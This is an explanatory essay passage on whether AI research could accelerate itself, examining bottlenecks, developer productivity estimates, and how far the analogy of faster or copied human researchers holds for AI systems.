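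Training time could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. At that rate, the copies could complete at most four runs in a row each year, however fast they think. They could instead keep improving an existing model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to shorten each run, but nobody knows how much this would help.

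### Developers' reports so far

Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much each improvement in AI now helps produce the next. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. If a whole point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive. They also estimate that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, so in that case each improvement would lead to another of about the same size.

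The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right, the gain was only about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

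Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for all software improvements combined. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself is reasonable, but the data don't rule out that it is.

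AI companies' other figures mostly describe how much AI they use. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But a company can hand a lot of work to AI without progressing much faster. The software developers who wrote 17 times as much code, for example, released only 1.3 times as many versions.

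Tests of research skill are more relevant. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about the next step in a research project with people's. Its 2025 models did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours to improve a program or training method. They are much worse at finding out why a complicated experiment has failed. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

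If copies are good at optimising programs but poor at diagnosing failures, research may speed up only for a while, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. The spurt would then end unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

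Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They agree that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. In a 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, gave 8%. The survey measured progress by the growth of effective compute, so new chips would count towards the threefold speed-up.

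AI companies could settle some of these questions with their own staff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI agents in place of some of the people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice both.

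## Whether a faster or copied human is the right model for an AI system

Most estimates of this kind assume that a developer's computers can do the work of a certain number of human researchers, each thinking a certain number of times faster than usual. This is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how closely an AI system resembles a person.

### How the analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument by analogy. Someone lists known similarities between a source and a target, then concludes that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is a person or team made faster or more numerous, and the target is an AI system.

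The philosopher of science Mary Hesse compared the source and target of an analogy in two columns, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities. For example, people and language models can both write programs and correct a draft when someone points out a mistake. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as a developer's ability to copy a model exactly. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share. For example, a person usually gets further with a hard problem in a year than in a day, but for many problems nobody knows whether an AI system would.

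A long list of similarities proves little if they are irrelevant to the conclusion, so another philosopher, Paul Bartha, sets two conditions. In the source (here, the human), the known similarities must have a clear connection to the inferred feature, and the target (the AI system) must not lack anything that this connection depends on. A faster person would achieve more because she can do every step of her job, builds on what she has learned, and notices most of her mistakes before they ruin the work. A model that writes as well as she does but lacks one of these abilities may gain much less from extra speed.

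Hesse herself held a stricter rule, that an analogy fails if the target turns out to lack an essential property of the source. Physicists once modelled heat flow on fluid flow, and in her view they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The encyclopedia objects that which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests, correctly, that among boxes with the same surface area the cube has the largest volume, although boxes and rectangles differ in many basic ways. Likewise, a difference between people and AI can undermine one conclusion without affecting another.

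### Possibility, minimum and multiplier

People compare AI systems to faster or more numerous humans to support three claims. The further down the table a claim is, the more closely AI systems must resemble humans for the comparison to support it.

| Claim | Likeness it requires |
|---|---|
| Possibility: an AI system could outperform people. | Some system that people could build, perhaps a brain emulation, works enough like a person to benefit from speed or numbers. |
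| Minimum: a particular system can do at least what the imagined people could. | That system has every ability the work requires, at the human level or above. |
| Multiplier: the system will be, for example, 50 times as productive. | At every step, it works exactly as much faster than a person as the claim assumes. |

If an AI system has talents that the imagined humans lack, the minimum claim still holds, but the multiplier is too low. Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of slow and fast companies gives a multiplier of 10 to 20, so it requires the AI system to resemble those humans most closely.

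Older analogies show the same pattern. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued from a few similarities between the Earth and the other planets that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. The philosopher Susan Stebbing later found this suggestive because it claimed so little, though John Stuart Mill thought people knew too little about the planets to say even that. Galileo drew a much stronger conclusion in 1610. He saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, as happens at sunrise over mountains on Earth, and inferred that the moon has mountains too. He could also estimate their height, because light and shadow behave the same way in both places.

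### What "human-level" means when abilities are uneven

Genewein and colleagues note that some of a system's abilities may be far above the human level and others below it, and that current models already outperform people in many respects. They therefore expect the first system that matches the median person on most tasks to be superhuman at many of them.

Suppose a competent engineer scores 1 on every skill, and a model scores 100 for recalling facts, 20 for writing code, 2 for judging designs and 0.3 for finding out why a system failed. The model's average is about 31, but it would be a poor replacement for an engineer who mostly investigates failures. By the time a better model scores 1 on investigating failures, it will probably score even higher on the other skills, so the developer never has a model that resembles one engineer.

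"Human-level" can therefore mean that a system matches people on average or that it matches them even at its weakest skill. A system that matches people on average will arrive sooner, but the minimum claim fails for every job that depends on one of its weak skills. If even the system's weakest skill is human-level, the minimum claim holds and the multiplier is probably too low. It is a mistake to combine the early arrival date of the first kind of system with the full abilities of the second.

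Adding copies of an AI system doesn't make up for a skill it is weak in, because every copy has the same weakness. The developer would have to hire people for that part of the work.

### Fast reading and slower thinking

Assigning each copy a single speed is also a simplification. A language model can process a whole document in parallel because the words are already there, but it has to write its own words one after another. So it can read a book thousands of times faster than a person, but its advantage in step-by-step reasoning is much smaller.

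Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives output speeds of 54 and 52 tokens a second for the two models at their highest settings. That is about 40 words a second, or four times the 10 words a second that AI 2027's forecast implies for human thought. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says customers can pay more for up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model. For Opus 5, this would be about ten times human thinking speed, the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 100. These figures overstate the models' advantage if they need more words than a person to work out the same step.

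Tools such as test programs take just as long to run for a fast copy as for a person. The table shows how this affects two eight-hour jobs if a copy reads 1,000 times faster than a person and thinks and writes four times faster.

| Job | Reading | Thinking and writing | Waiting for tools | Time for the copy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2.9 times |
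| Reviewing documents | 7.5 hours | 0.5 hours | None | 8 minutes | 60 times |

The copy's multiplier therefore varies by job. This does not affect the minimum claim, because no step takes the copy longer than it would take a person.

### A century with fixed parameters

A person who had a hundred years to think would learn new subjects, drop old beliefs and develop judgment that she could not fully explain. But most language models work with fixed parameters, so what a copy learns on the job has to fit into its context or its notes.

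Artificial Analysis lists a context of one million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At 54 tokens a second, a copy would fill it with its own writing in about five hours. A person thinking at 10 words a second would take about 21 hours to produce as much, so a century of human thought would fill roughly 40,000 such contexts. The right human comparison may be a relay of 40,000 capable newcomers, each working for a day and leaving notes for the next, rather than one scholar with a hundred years. The relay could achieve a lot, as science does, though scientists work for much longer before others take over. But it would lose everything nobody wrote down, and no member would have more than a day's practice.

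Some evidence suggests that today's agents do run out of useful things to do. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, examined a METR chart of the length of task that agents could complete against the cost of running them. Every agent's curve eventually flattened, while the curve for human engineers was almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. This difference arises partly because METR measures the length of a task by how long people take. Some agents also improved suddenly at the end of a run, so they may have been making progress that the chart did not show.

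If a system stops improving after a few hours, the minimum claim fails for work that requires years of learning. Current products have fixed parameters, but developers can change that. They could also train a model on other copies' recorded experience, though Genewein and colleagues warn that observing someone else's experience may not be enough to learn to make decisions. For example, a recording of a negotiation does not show how the other side would have answered a different offer.

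### Mistakes on long jobs

Suppose that each step of a job carries a 1% risk of a mistake that ruins the result unless the worker catches it.

| Steps | Chance of success if the worker catches no mistakes | Chance of success if the worker catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

People finish long projects because they catch most of their mistakes. A faster copy that catches none reaches its first fatal mistake sooner. It could use some of its extra time to check its work, but this helps only with mistakes it can recognise.

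A copy of an AI system that matches an engineer on tasks that take an afternoon may not match her on tasks that take a month. According to Ord, Claude Opus 4.1 could complete half of the software tasks that take an engineer two hours. If its risk of failure per hour stayed constant, it would complete one in 16 eight-hour tasks and about one in a million 40-hour tasks. Newer models can do much longer tasks, so this decline begins later for them, and the actual risk may not be constant.

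Dividing the job can change this. If somebody can check the work every two hours, and restore a saved version of the copy whenever it has gone wrong, the 40-hour task becomes 20 two-hour tasks. With a 50% chance of success at each attempt, the copy needs about 40 attempts on average, or 80 hours' worth of an engineer's work. Mistakes then reduce the multiplier, but the minimum claim still holds except for work that nobody can judge until the end.

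### Many copies or fast ones

Claims about AI workforces often give a number of copies and a speed for each, which invites readers to multiply them. On fixed hardware the two figures compete. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives the basic relation:

total tokens per second = copies running together / seconds each copy needs per token.

Running more copies of a model on one chip raises total output only up to a point. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a small model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. Fetching the parameters from memory takes about 7 milliseconds, so a copy running alone can write at most about 145 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.045 milliseconds, so roughly 150 copies could share each fetch before the arithmetic took as long as the fetching. Beyond that number, extra copies only slow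 the others down. *SLIM* (2026) found this pattern in four small models. Total output rose almost in proportion to the number of requests at first, then levelled off while the delay kept growing.

Running a large modern model faster can sharply reduce the number of copies that the same hardware can run. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests comparing AI hardware. In one setup, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Speed rose about tenfold while total output fell about thirtyfold, which implies about 300 times fewer copies. A data centre that could run 500,000 copies at 25 tokens a second could run only about 1,600 at 260. Multiplying 500,000 copies by the higher speed would therefore overstate the total output about 300-fold.

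In the same tests, a program called TileRT ran one copy of GLM-5, an open Chinese model, at 494 tokens a second, about 37 times human thinking speed. That copy took up an entire eight-chip server. Long projects are harder to speed up. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* includes a test that imitates long sessions of work with tools, and none of the hardware with results could run DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second. Lian and colleagues found that strict limits on the wait for a reply reduced one model's total output by 15% when its context held 8,000 tokens and by 60% when it held 64,000.

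Adding chips speeds up each copy only to a point, because chips that share one model have to wait for each other's messages. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a developer could quadruple a model's speed for each doubling of the cost per token if those messages took no time. In practice, speed grows with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the bandwidth. Speed also falls with the square root of a model's size, so if a developer needs a model four times as large to reach the human level, each copy will run about half as fast.

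The price of running a model faster has changed quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal rate, for a version of Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast (Willison, 2026). The fast version of the newer Opus 5.5 costs $40 per million. Prices also reflect what customers will pay, so they are only a rough guide to what the hardware can do.

### What an hour of work costs

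How many copies a company runs also depends on what they cost compared with people. Ord calculates an hourly rate by dividing an agent's cost for a task by the hours a person would need to do it. The rates below come from his reading of METR's chart.

| Worker | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
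| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

GPT-5's lower rate is for tasks of about 45 minutes, and its higher rate is for tasks of two hours. It therefore cost about $10 on the shorter task and $240 on the longer one, which is 25 times the money for less than three times the work. An agent also fails half the time at the limit of its ability. *Cost-of-Pass* proposes measuring the expected cost of a correct solution instead. If somebody could recognise the failures and retry with the same chance of success, a correct solution to the two-hour task would cost $480 from GPT-5 and $240 from an engineer.

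Ord concludes that the hourly cost of the best agents may be rising exponentially, which would leave practical use further and further behind what agents can do in METR's tests. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, all now old, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may be several times too high.

The price of a given task can fall while each new model makes harder and more expensive tasks possible, so his claim can hold alongside evidence of falling prices. *Cost-of-Pass* found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. If both trends hold, copies would be cheapest for work that earlier models could already do and scarcest for the hardest work, where Amodei's country of geniuses would matter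 most.

### Ways of working that people do not have

Some differences favour AI systems. Copies don't tire or lose interest, and a developer can stop one for a month and then resume it in the middle of a thought. A developer can also duplicate a copy in the middle of a project. For example, five duplicates could each try a different way to continue a proof, with only the successful one kept.

A developer can also trade the number of copies for speed during a project. SemiAnalysis notes that a company can use software to switch ordinary AI chips between fast and high-volume work from hour to hour. Suppose a set of chips can run either 300 copies at normal speed or one copy at ten times that speed, which is roughly the tradeoff in SemiAnalysis's tests. Suppose also that a project starts with a ten-day chain of dependent steps and ends with 300 separate one-day pieces.

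| Use of the chips | Chain | Separate pieces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 copies throughout | 10 days | 1 day | 11 days |
| One fast copy throughout | 1 day | 30 days | 31 days |
| One fast copy, then 300 copies | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |

An AI system could switch from running 300 copies to running one very fast copy, and back again a day later, which no human organisation can do with its employees. Advantages like this strengthen the minimum claim and mean that a multiplier taken from human teams is too low.

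For some differences, even the direction of the effect is unknown. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to find the ones that matter. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data may not learn to do this because they may never need to. If he is right, the fast communication that helps copies cooperate could also make them worse at forming new concepts. Models may have picked up human abstractions from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

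### When a difference defeats the argument

One practical test of the comparison is whether more hardware could make up for a difference between the AI system and a person. If a model uses 20 times as many words as a person for each step, the speed multiplier is 20 times too high. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the developer makes up the loss in about 16 months. Slow tools and high prices also change only the multiplier, as long as the work still gets done.

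If a system cannot do a necessary step of a job, or stops learning before it understands the problem, extra hardware does not help and the minimum claim fails for that job. Errors that copies share have the same effect, because beyond a certain number, more copies add almost nothing to their combined judgment. The claim can still hold for other jobs, and for the same job if people supply what is missing.

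The possibility claim is much harder to refute, because it does not depend on any particular system. Someone would have to show that no machine could ever do what a brain does, or that people would gain nothing from more time or more colleagues. The history of science is strong evidence that people do gain from both.

Failures alone do not show which kind of difference caused them. Developers can test this by giving the same system ten times as much time, or running ten times as many copies, and measuring whether the results improve. If they don't, the multiplier for that system and task is close to 1 over that range, however fast the system produces tokens. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a plateau in one model is only weak evidence of a plateau in the next.
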